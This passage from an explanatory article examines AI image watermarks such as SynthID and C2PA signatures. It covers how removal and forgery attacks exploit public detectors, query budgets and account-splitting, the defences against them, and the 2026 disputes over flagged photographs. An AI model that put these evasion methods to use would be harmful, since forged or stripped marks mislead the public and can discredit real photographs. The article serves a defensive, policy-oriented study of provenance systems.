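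The attacker can also stop early and accept more damage to the picture. The table shows how much each coefficient must change, on average, to move a typical picture to the threshold from either side. For comparison, the real mark changes each coefficient by 1. The last column assumes ten checks a day, which is roughly the limit for images in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

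| Values of the mark learned | Typical change per coefficient | Time at ten checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.7 years |

SynthID's decoder is a neural network rather than a correlation, and its marks depend on the picture, so what an attacker learns about the detector's decision boundary from one image may not hold for another. But the attacker can work on a single picture. To remove a mark, they look for the smallest change that makes the detector stop reporting it. To forge one, they start with a picture that the detector reports as marked and gradually turn it into the target photograph, keeping only changes that leave the detector still reporting a mark. Attacks like this on ordinary image classifiers have typically taken thousands of queries per picture. WRATH needed fewer than 100 because it learned most of what it used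 from a collection of marked images.

### Four levels of access

Cayre and colleagues call this attack a threat whenever the opponent has access to a detector. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a technology-policy blog, concluded that watermarks work best when no publicly available device contains the detector. That arrangement suits a copyright owner, who may be the only person who needs to find the mark. A provenance mark is meant to inform other people, so keeping its detector private defeats much of its purpose.

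| Arrangement | Who can check a picture | Effect on removal | Effect on forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detector | The provider | Attackers can't confirm that the mark is gone | Attackers can't confirm that a copied mark passes |
| Trusted partners | The provider and those it selects | Attackers learn a little from published findings | The same |
| Public query service | Anyone who trusts the provider's answer | Attackers can stop at the lightest change that works | Attackers can test and refine forgeries |
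| Published detector weights | Anyone, on their own computer | Attackers can calculate the change directly | Attackers can do the same, unless the payload stops them |

Gowal and colleagues consider internal use the safest, because the provider can control who has access to the models, the keys and the pairs of marked and unmarked images. Internal use still doesn't stop attacks that need no detector, such as redrawing a picture, copying its starting noise or having an AI editor add a watermark to a real photograph.

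Trusted partners make some of the detector's answers public. When Snopes reported a SynthID mark in the picture of Mitch McConnell, whoever had posted it learned that the mark had survived the screenshots. But one answer per published article is far too slow for a sensitivity attack. The drawback of relying on partners is that the provider must choose whom to trust, and a small newsroom or an accused person may be left out. OpenAI limits text checks to organisations with a qualifying use, such as research institutions, but lets anyone check an image.

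A public query service lets anyone check an image, but the provider still runs the detector, so a court or newspaper has to trust the provider's result. Running the detector also lets the provider see every query and refuse some of them.

Publishing a detector's weights lets people verify watermarks independently, but it also lets attackers query a private copy without limit and use the network's internals to calculate which pixels to change. Ni and colleagues' redraws, for example, erased every TrustMark message only when guided by TrustMark's decoder.

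Gowal and colleagues expect removal to be so easy against open models that defending against it becomes less relevant. Forgery then matters more, and they propose to limit it through the choice of payload. If the provider derives each payload from a private key, a forger can make the decoder report a mark but can't invent a message that the provider would recognise. The forger could still read a valid message from someone else's marked picture and copy it. Publishing one model can also make others in the same family easier to attack, because attacks computed against one network often work on similar ones.

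### Why anyone may check a digital signature

C2PA metadata avoids this problem by using digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key, which is of no practical help in producing new signatures. Repeatedly querying the verifier doesn't help a forger either. Verification fails the same way whether one byte of the signed data has changed or the whole file is different, so a failed attempt doesn't show the forger how to improve the next one.

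A watermark detector has to accept pictures that have changed, so there must be a border between pictures that are similar enough and pictures that aren't. An attacker can find that border and follow it. In spread-spectrum marking, the detector uses the same secret sequence as the embedder, so anyone able to detect a mark can also write or erase one.

Giving the detector a different secret doesn't solve this by itself. SynthID has separate networks for writing and reading the watermark, but someone who held the reading network could calculate which changes to an image raise or lower its score. Designers of classical watermarks also tried separate keys for embedding and detection, and researchers attacked two of those designs using only the detection key.

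Because signed metadata is easily lost, OpenAI checks for both credentials and watermarks. Its developer interface reports a picture's credentials as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and can include the issuer's name. It reports the SynthID watermark only as detected or not detected. An attacker can delete the credentials immediately, but can't use the checker to forge them.

### Publicly checkable marks for images

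A provider could compute a hash of the image that survives ordinary edits, sign it with a private key, and embed the signature in the pixels as a watermark. Anyone could then extract the signature, recompute the hash and check that the two match. In 2025, Fairoze and colleagues defined a scheme with these properties in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. They proved that it can exist in theory, but concluded that building some of its parts would require a major advance in deep learning. They also found that no existing scheme combined robustness, resistance to forgery and public detection.

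One obstacle is that everybody needs the hashing network to check a picture, so forgers have it too. Tripwire-WM's detector accepted most forgeries once the forger had its hashing network. Such a forgery would carry a genuine signature, and the false match would come from the hash.

The program that extracts the signature must be public as well, which helps anyone who wants to destroy the mark. And a signature is long. A common modern type takes 512 bits, and a single wrong bit makes it invalid. SynthID-O's decoder misreads about 10% of payload bits after the harshest combinations of edits. Information theory gives the least number of bits that can carry a 512-bit message reliably at that error rate:

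512 / (1 − *H*(0.1)) ≈ 964

At a 10% error rate, errors use up about 0.469 of each bit's capacity, which is *H*(0.1). The mark would need in theory at least about seven times SynthID-O's 136 bits in the same picture, and practical codes need more. Each bit would have less room and probably a higher error rate. A publicly checkable mark of this kind is therefore less robust to ordinary editing as well as to deliberate removal.

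A more practical design keeps the signature outside the picture. C2PA allows a watermark to serve as a "soft binding", a short identifier that can be used to find a signed record in a database when the image's metadata is gone. Anyone who can read the identifier can look up the record and verify its signature. A forger can copy the identifier onto another photograph, but the record will still describe the original picture, so a viewer who compares the two may notice the mismatch. The lookup still fails if someone removes the identifier or the database is unavailable.

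### How SynthID's detector became public

Google has moved through most of these levels of access. It first used the detector internally, according to the European Broadcasting Union. On 20 May 2025, it opened a web portal to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Kohli 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Later that year, it let ordinary users check pictures in the Gemini app, while journalists continued to test the portal (Google, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). It then added checks to Chrome and Search.

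OpenAI opened a public checker in May 2026 and added access for developers' software on 31 July. Google's portal opened to everyone on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it would soon support Apple's marks. Attackers could therefore already get answers about some SynthID marks before October, but Google's portal covers more providers and gives users the result without a chatbot.

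Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account, according to Novak. The site returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A positive result can also name the provider, as in a screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), which states that Google AI made the file. Novak found the wording "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner" for a negative result.

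Reports differ on whether the site also shows where in a picture the mark is. Voss reported that it can highlight marked regions, while Rijo, who cites the site's own explanations, mentions locations only for video and audio. A map of marked regions would reveal much more than a yes-or-no answer, because it would show an attacker which parts of a picture still need altering.

When Gowal and colleagues set out their security goal, only trusted testers had access to the portal. Because Google keeps the models private, they aimed to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale". A black-box attacker can submit images and read the answers but can't inspect the networks. The networks are still private, but the public website gives black-box access to anyone with an account.

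The words "at scale" limit the goal to bulk attacks. Increasing the effort needed per picture hinders someone who wants to strip marks from a million pictures, but it does little to protect a photographer from someone who can spend weeks trying to discredit one news photograph.

Google may have missed even its limited goal for resisting removal. Gowal and colleagues made sure that SynthID withstands weak regeneration, such as compressing and rebuilding a picture with a neural network, but Cao and colleagues removed the mark with a light diffusion redraw. Their attack doesn't depend on the detector's answers, so taking the website offline would not stop it. Forgery remains unproven for SynthID, but a forger can learn more from each answer than someone removing the mark, so the main security risk of opening the detector is probably forgery.

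### Reducing what the answers reveal

A daily limit on checks makes a full sensitivity attack slow, but it barely affects someone who needs only a few answers. WRATH's forgeries passed Amazon's detector 14% of the time on average. If each attempt independently had that chance, a forger with ten checks would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph aren't fully independent, so the forger might need more.

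Attackers can also split their queries among many accounts. Google receives about a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. A thousand accounts making ten checks each could send the 10,000 queries of the spread-spectrum example in one day, which would be only about 1% of that traffic. Google's terms ban bulk checking by software, and OpenAI forbids repeated queries meant to reverse-engineer or remove a mark. A company can close an account for breaking these rules, but only if it recognises the attack.

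A sensitivity attack can be recognised because it produces a long run of nearly identical pictures. Google's site keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, which could help reveal a run made within that time. But a fake that spreads widely produces a similar pattern, as thousands of people upload their own crops and screenshots of it. Blocking those uploads would stop the public from using the checker when it is most useful.

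A provider can also make each answer less informative by returning only yes or no. Jiang and colleagues report that Amazon's detector labels its findings as low, medium or high confidence. An attacker can watch that label fall or rise before the verdict changes, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only when the picture crosses the threshold. Fact-checkers, however, would no longer be able to distinguish a strong detection from a marginal one. WRATH used only yes-or-no answers, so this restriction doesn't rule out an efficient attack.

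Linnartz and van Dijk proposed a method that reduces the leak by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold reduction would raise the minimum in the example from 10,000 queries to 10 million. One classical way to obscure the threshold is to answer at random when a score is close to it. An attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, unless the detector always gives the same answer for the same file. Even then, the attacker can change an unimportant pixel to make a new file and get a new answer. The randomness also affects honest users, who can get different results for two copies of a damaged picture.

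An abstention zone instead separates the threshold for reporting a mark from the threshold for reporting none. Suppose the detector for the 100-bit mark reports a mark at 75 matches or more, reports none below 65, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. A forger must still gain about 25 matches to get a positive result, but a remover must spoil 36 bits of an intact mark to get a negative one, up from 26 with a single threshold of 75. Only about 18 in 10,000 ordinary photographs would fall into the zone by chance.

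Reporting unclear cases as "inconclusive" improves resistance to both removal and forgery only if the attacker needs a definite result. Someone trying to cast doubt on a photograph may be satisfied with "inconclusive". The benefit for removal also disappears if the website shows an inconclusive result as "not detected". Google's portal has two outcomes, while Google's instructions for the Gemini app include a third for unclear cases, such as very simple pictures or small edits.

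Changing the key from time to time limits how long an attacker can use what they have learned. It helps against removal as soon as the provider starts using the new key, because knowing the old one doesn't reveal the marks on new pictures. It doesn't help against forgery until the detector stops accepting the old key, because until then a forger can keep adding old marks to new photographs. But the detector will then also fail to recognize genuine pictures marked with the old key.

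Keeping old keys makes false matches more likely. A provider that changed keys monthly and kept them all would have 60 after five years. In the 100-bit example with a threshold of 75, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least one key rises from about 0.3 in a million with one key to 17 in a million with 60. The provider could raise the threshold to compensate, but the detector would then miss more damaged marks.

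New versions of the whole watermark raise the same difficulty. Gowal and colleagues expect several generations of SynthID marks to circulate together, which takes more computing power and complicates the detector's decisions. They also warn that later versions may inherit a weakness from earlier ones. A forger can also choose whichever accepted version is easiest to copy.

The provider can update the decoder much more freely, but how much this helps depends on the attack. If a remover used the detector to find the smallest change that would hide the mark, most of the mark is still in the picture, with a score just below the old threshold, and an improved decoder may find it. If redrawing the image has destroyed the mark, no update can recover it. A new decoder can also reject a forgery that barely passed the old one, but by then people may have shared the earlier result as evidence that the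 photograph was AI-generated.

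## What a found or missing mark shows about a disputed picture

A detector can mislead people about a picture even when nobody has attacked the watermark. A provider's AI tool may add a genuine mark to a real photograph when someone edits it, and a fake has no mark to remove if the generator that made it doesn't add one. Several disputes in 2026 depended on one of these situations or on a fault in the checking software.

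### Real photographs with genuine marks

In March 2026, a sharp photograph spread online of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man, moments after parachuting from his jet. Some news outlets published it. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found Google's SynthID mark in the picture, and the pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand. But the event appears to have been real. According to AFP's report, carried by Dawn, a video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier, blurry version of the photograph that matched the sharp one exactly. Somebody had probably used Google's AI to sharpen the blurry version.

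AFP describes a similar picture, also carrying Google's mark, of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq. There was a fire, but the original photograph shows a far smaller one with less smoke.

The detector was right both times. Google says a mark means that its AI created or edited all or part of the image. Readers often take it to mean more. Gizmodo (2025) told them that if Gemini finds the watermark in a photo, "you know it's not real." Readers who followed that advice would have dismissed the pilot's landing along with the invented detail in his face and hands.

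A yes-or-no result doesn't show how much AI changed, or whether the change matters. In Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026), a Scottish National Party spokesperson explains that the party quickly edited a campaign photograph because sunlight obscured a billboard. The published version had garbled signs and blurred faces, although agency photographs of the same event were clear. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes a picture in which someone changed the ethnicity of a politician's supporters. Full Fact doesn't report a SynthID mark in either case, but if both editors had used a tool that adds one, the detector would have given the same result for both images.

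A map of the marked regions would help if the tool had marked only the part it changed. It would help less with a sharpened photograph, because the AI may have redrawn the whole picture.

Stronger watermarking helps the mark on a lightly edited photograph survive more screenshots and crops. Anyone who wants to discredit a photograph can still do so easily by having an AI editor make a small change and then circulating the result. This takes much less skill than imprinting a copied mark, and content binding doesn't prevent it.

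### Fakes without a mark

Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, noted on the day the detector opened to everyone that it can't catch every AI fake. TNW had made the same point in July about pictures from open-source models and from companies outside the SynthID programme. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The share of AI pictures with a mark could be higher than 38%, because some of the largest providers add one.

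A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a fact-checker has 200 disputed pictures, 100 AI fakes and 100 authentic ones. Sixty of the fakes come from generators that add a mark, and the detector still finds 50 of those marks. It reports no mark in the other 150 pictures, 50 of which are fakes. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake from one half to one third.

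If the watermark were impossible to remove, the detector would find all 60 marks. The 140 pictures with no detected mark would still include 40 fakes, or 29%. A negative result would be only slightly more reliable, because most of the missed fakes never had a mark. If the person who made a fake deliberately chose an unmarked generator, a negative result is no evidence that the picture is authentic.

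The result also depends on which providers' marks the checker covers. According to Google's help page in July 2026, Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own tools, although other companies had begun using SynthID. A picture from ChatGPT could therefore get a negative result even if its mark was intact.

### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

The fake picture of Senator McConnell in a hospital bed is the clearest success for a provenance mark. An account on X posted it on 7 July 2026. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark, indicating that OpenAI's tools had generated the picture. Headlines in TNW and eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) named Google. The watermark is Google's, but readers could think that Google's generator had produced the fake.

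Besides the mark, Payne points out tubes that merge into one another, waxy skin and distorted machines, and he found no credible news outlet reporting the scene. The picture would have looked doubtful without the mark, but the mark identified the provider and didn't depend on anyone's judgement about skin texture.

On 12 July, McConnell's office released another photograph of him, with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Social media users, including the conservative activist Laura Loomer, suggested that parts of it were AI-generated. Others thought it was an old photograph, and X's chatbot Grok wrongly dated it to April 2023. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) reports that neither Google's nor OpenAI's checker found a mark.

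Those results couldn't settle the dispute, because a fake from an unmarked generator would have produced them too. PolitiFact relied on other evidence. Two forensic specialists found no sign of AI generation, and PolitiFact found no copy of the picture online from before 12 July. A *Washington Post* reporter said the newspaper in McConnell's hand matched the paper's sports page from that day. Each check took more work than uploading a file but gave better evidence of authenticity than the missing mark.

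### Contradictory answers from Gemini

In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene on X with Levy Armstrong crying. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened when its journalists asked Gemini to check the pictures for SynthID.

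They uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two and that Noem's picture appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this result. Google then told the journalists that it couldn't reproduce it, so they tried again, and Gemini called the White House picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, without mentioning SynthID. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini said a SynthID analysis showed that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

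The White House picture was altered, whichever answer was right. Noem's version shows a different expression, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she wasn't crying, and the White House didn't dispute the alteration. Whether Google's AI made the change is still unknown.

The second answer was a chatbot error, since Gemini described an expression that wasn't in the picture and didn't report a watermark check. The first and third answers conflict. The chatbot may have misreported the detector's result in either one, or the detector may have found a mark that wasn't there or missed one that was. The Intercept had no independent tool to check this. Google's standalone detector now allows a better test of the same file, though Google may have changed the decoder since January.

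Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found a different fault by testing files whose origins he knew. He had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and turn it into a short video, and he took a photograph and a video of a person with an ordinary camera phone. In four separate chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID mark, then did the same with another. Gemini repeated its first answer every time. It therefore reported that a real photograph was marked when he uploaded it after an AI picture, and that an AI picture was unmarked when he uploaded it after a real photograph.

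After each question, Gemini displayed a graphic showing that it was contacting a detection tool, so users had good reason to trust the answer. Schenk suspects that the fault arose because Google had built the detector into a chatbot. Changing the watermark or its threshold would not have corrected it. Google's fix had reached all users by 16 July, and Schenk's tests seemed to confirm that it worked.

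This fault doesn't easily explain The Intercept's first result. If Gemini had repeated its answer for the first file, it should have reported Noem's picture as marked too.

### Five pictures from politicians

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the standalone detector opened to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

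Full Fact describes the images as "apparently real", and that caution is justified. A politician may not know what an assistant, a photographer or a phone's editing software did to a picture before it was posted, or may not think of brightening a photograph as using AI. The SNP's reply about its billboard left the question open, because the spokesperson insisted that the people were real but didn't say whether AI had edited the picture. A detector can correctly flag an edit even when the person who posted the picture is right that the event happened.

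The detector may also have been wrong. Google's update doesn't show whether it was, because the update could have corrected false detections or changed how the tool explains small edits. If the false positive rate were one in a million, random false alarms would be an unlikely explanation, because Full Fact would have had to check about five million unmarked pictures to expect five false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have had to check about 5,000. A fault that affected a particular kind of picture could produce five errors among far fewer.

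The table separates the possible explanations for the main cases.

| Case | AI generation or editing | Detector error | Chatbot error | Forged mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in Kuwait, March | Edited, according to the evidence | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| McConnell in hospital, July | Generated | No sign | None, because OpenAI's checker is not a chatbot | No sign |
| White House picture, January | Altered, but the tool is unknown | Possible | Clear in the second answer, possible in the others | No sign |
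| Test files in one chat, July | Known for every file | No sign | Demonstrated | None |
| Five politicians' images, October | Possible, despite the denials | Possible | No sign | No sign |

None of these cases documents a deliberate forgery of a mark on a news photograph. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful forgery would look much like an AI-edited photograph, and investigators would need an earlier copy or the provider's help to tell the difference. People who want to discredit a photograph also have easier options, such as using an AI editor on it or calling it fake.

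### How many false flags to expect

Google receives roughly one million verification requests a day. If all of them were for images, and 900,000 of those images had no mark, a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 900 images a day, while a rate of one in a million would flag about one. Gowal and colleagues used 0.1% to compare watermarks, but the public detector may well use a much stricter setting.

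The 900 errors make a positive result less reliable when people submit fewer marked images. In the table, the detector is assumed to find 99% of the marks.

| Marked images in a million | Marks found | Share of flags that are false at a rate of 0.1% | Share of flags that are false at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.9% | about 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 91% | 1% |

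The first row could describe a public checker, where people mostly upload pictures they already suspect. The last could describe a news agency scanning its photo archive. At the 0.1% setting, the same detector's positive results would be quite reliable in the first case, but about ten out of eleven would be wrong in the second. A screening system therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than a tool for checking pictures people already doubt.

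A detector normally gives the same file the same score, so repeating the test doesn't correct an error. If a detector wrongly flagged a photographer's picture, the photographer and anyone else who checked that file would keep getting the same result. A newspaper that treated several people's results as independent confirmation would be counting one error several times.

AI editing can cause far more authentic photographs to be flagged than random error does. If one authentic photograph in a thousand has passed through an editor that adds a mark, a million authentic photographs include 1,000 genuine marks. At the stricter setting, random error adds only one false flag. Lowering the false positive rate further would therefore barely help someone who wants to know whether the event in a marked photograph happened.

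Fact-checkers see a different mix of pictures. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks. As a rough example, suppose 250 of 1,000 disputed pictures are AI fakes, half of those fakes have a detectable mark, and 1% of the 750 authentic pictures have a mark from an AI editor. The detector would flag 125 fakes and seven or eight edited photographs. A false positive rate of 0.1% would add about one more photograph. About 6% of the flagged pictures would then be photographs of real events, most of them flagged because of editing.

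These calculations leave out deliberate forgery. Even if forgery is very rare, a forger can choose the photograph for which a false result would do the most damage.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone embarrassed by a real picture can more easily call it fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A forged watermark or a fake picture can make the denial more convincing, though neither is required.

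A dispute before the Makerfield by-election in June 2026 involved two versions of a picture. The first showed people with campaign material for the Reform UK candidate beside a man whose sign said he would rather vote for Jimmy Savile, a serial sex abuser, than for Labour. The second replaced the sign with a campaign banner. Lee Anderson, a Reform MP, shared the second version as "the original picture" and mocked people who believed the first. According to Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026), a forensic expert found that AI had altered the second version, and neither he nor Full Fact found evidence that the first was false.

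Full Fact found no watermark in the first picture, but this was only weak evidence that it was real. A councillor who appears in it then apologised for posing with the sign. Anderson's post was gone within hours, but many posts that called the altered picture real remained online. There is no evidence that he knew the picture was altered, and the denial could be just as effective if he didn't know.

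An AI detector can appear to lend technical support to such denials. When Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a cafe to counter rumours that he had been killed, social media users cited the detection tool Hive, which rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that comparisons with other images of the cafe confirmed that the video was genuine. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and caused the false result.

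Unlike a watermark detector, Hive judges whether content looks artificial. Blachez and colleagues tested Hive and four other such detectors on 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war. The tools wrongly classified a photograph as AI-generated in ten of the 75 tests, and one tool made six of those errors. The sample is small, and some photographs from war zones have the blur and high contrast that confuse such tools. A watermark detector with a false positive rate of even 0.1% should do much better on photographs not edited with AI.

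The same test shows why editing is harder to handle. Blachez and colleagues used AI to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background detail in the 15 photographs. The tools then classified between 27% and 93% of the edited photographs as AI-generated, depending on the tool. The companies behind the tools evidently don't agree on how much editing makes a photograph "AI". A SynthID detector avoids this question by reporting any marked edit, but the public must then decide whether the edit changed anything important.

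A wrong result from a watermark detector may do more harm than one from an ordinary AI detector because people have better reason to trust the watermark detector. Schenk calls a detected SynthID mark "a very strong indicator" that AI was used. Someone who forged a mark would exploit that trust. But because a mark might be forged, someone who really did make a fake could also claim that an enemy had added the mark. Every published forgery attack makes this excuse a little more plausible, whether or not the attack works on the system in question.

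These cases show that people call authentic pictures fake and cite detectors as evidence, but not how many viewers changed their minds or whether a watermark result persuades more people than a denial alone.

### Earlier copies and signed metadata

Many of the disputes became clearer when somebody found another picture of the same event. AFP had a blurry version of the pilot photograph, The Intercept had Noem's version of the arrest, and the SNP's billboard appeared in agency photographs. An earlier copy can show what an edit changed, which a watermark alone usually can't. Earlier copies also help against forgery, because an unmarked copy from before the dispute suggests that someone added the mark later.

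Signed metadata can make an earlier copy more trustworthy. Cameras from Nikon, Leica and Sony can attach C2PA metadata, as can Adobe Photoshop. This signed record, called a manifest, includes a cryptographic hash of the file. If a forger adds an AI mark to the photograph, the pixels change and the manifest no longer matches the file. The photographer can then publish the original, whose signature is still valid.

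This works only if the photographer used such a camera and kept the file. Platforms often recompress pictures, which also breaks the match, so a missing or invalid signature on a circulating copy doesn't show that anyone tampered with the picture. A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, and the signer can still leave out important information.

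In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues took watermarked AI-generated pictures and signed them with manifests that recorded an edit in ordinary photo software and didn't mention AI. They didn't have to break the cryptography, because the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to disclose that a picture came from AI. Each picture then had a valid signature and a detectable watermark, which were contradictory evidence of its origin.

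They then proposed checking both together. The table uses their names for the combinations and adds what each could mean for a disputed photograph.

| Signed metadata | AI watermark | Name in the paper | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent zone | An ordinary photograph, or a fake with no surviving mark |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance | An AI picture, an AI-edited photograph or a forged mark |
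| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content | A signed photograph, or an unmarked fake with misleading metadata |
| Valid and discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | AI made or edited the picture |
| Valid but doesn't disclose AI | Found | Authenticated fake | A disguised fake, an undisclosed AI edit or a forged mark |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The team generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark where the experiment required it. The test images included four combinations of watermark and metadata, plus versions that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

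The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived three ordinary edits. Once the software has checked whether the signature is valid, whether the metadata mentions AI and whether the watermark is present, it only has to look up the category in the table. The team also signed the files with certificates it had issued itself, so a checker that accepts only recognised signers might have rejected them.

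The name "authenticated fake" also fits only if the watermark is right and the metadata misleading. That was true in the experiment because every picture was AI-generated. But a forger could add an AI mark to a real photograph and sign the result as an ordinary edit, and the joint check would put it in the same category. It would do the same with a real photograph that someone had sharpened with AI without disclosing it. The joint check can find contradictions, but resolving one requires other evidence, preferably the signed original.

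### What a provider's records could settle

The provider records described earlier could help resolve such a contradiction, because they let a detector accept a mark only if the picture also matches a stored entry. If a forger has copied a mark onto a photograph, the entry for that mark should describe a different picture.

Comparing the disputed picture with the one the provider stored could catch a copied mark that Tripwire-WM might miss because the two pictures are similar. A news photograph and an AI picture of much the same scene could have similar content codes, but a closer comparison might reveal different people or background details. This depends on how much detail the provider kept, since a short numerical description might be too coarse.

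Checking a picture against the provider's record wouldn't expose someone who had used the provider's own editor on a real photograph, because the provider did produce the edited version and it would match. To show what the editor changed, the provider would also need the user's original upload. Keeping both versions would give investigators better evidence, but the provider would hold a large collection of users' private photographs, including many that nobody will ever dispute.

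A missing record doesn't prove forgery, since the provider may have deleted the entry or the picture may have changed too much for the search to work.

Another limit is that outsiders can't inspect a provider's records. They have to rely on the provider to search them and publish what it finds, even when its own product is in question. In the White House case, The Intercept gave Google the files it had tested and information about its request, so that the company could check its Gemini and SynthID logs. Google didn't explain the contradictory answers. Those were records of checks, but the same difficulty would apply to records of generated pictures.

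### Legal requirements

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't mention forged marks. A regulator could argue that a mark isn't reliable if anyone can copy it onto a real photograph, but the text sets no test for either reliability or robustness.

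The article exempts AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material a user supplies. Brightening a billboard could qualify, but sharpening a face until it gains invented detail would be harder to defend. The exemption removes the duty to mark such pictures but doesn't forbid marking them, so a detector may still find a mark in a lightly edited photograph.

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as is feasible and reasonable. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. The law does not require the disclosure to be difficult to copy or forge.

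The California law also requires providers to offer a free public detection tool, though they may limit access in response to demonstrable security risks. A provider therefore can't keep its detector private just to make attacks harder. Providers must also collect feedback on how well the tool works, so a photographer can report a wrong result, but the law doesn't set out a procedure for correcting a false "AI-made" verdict.
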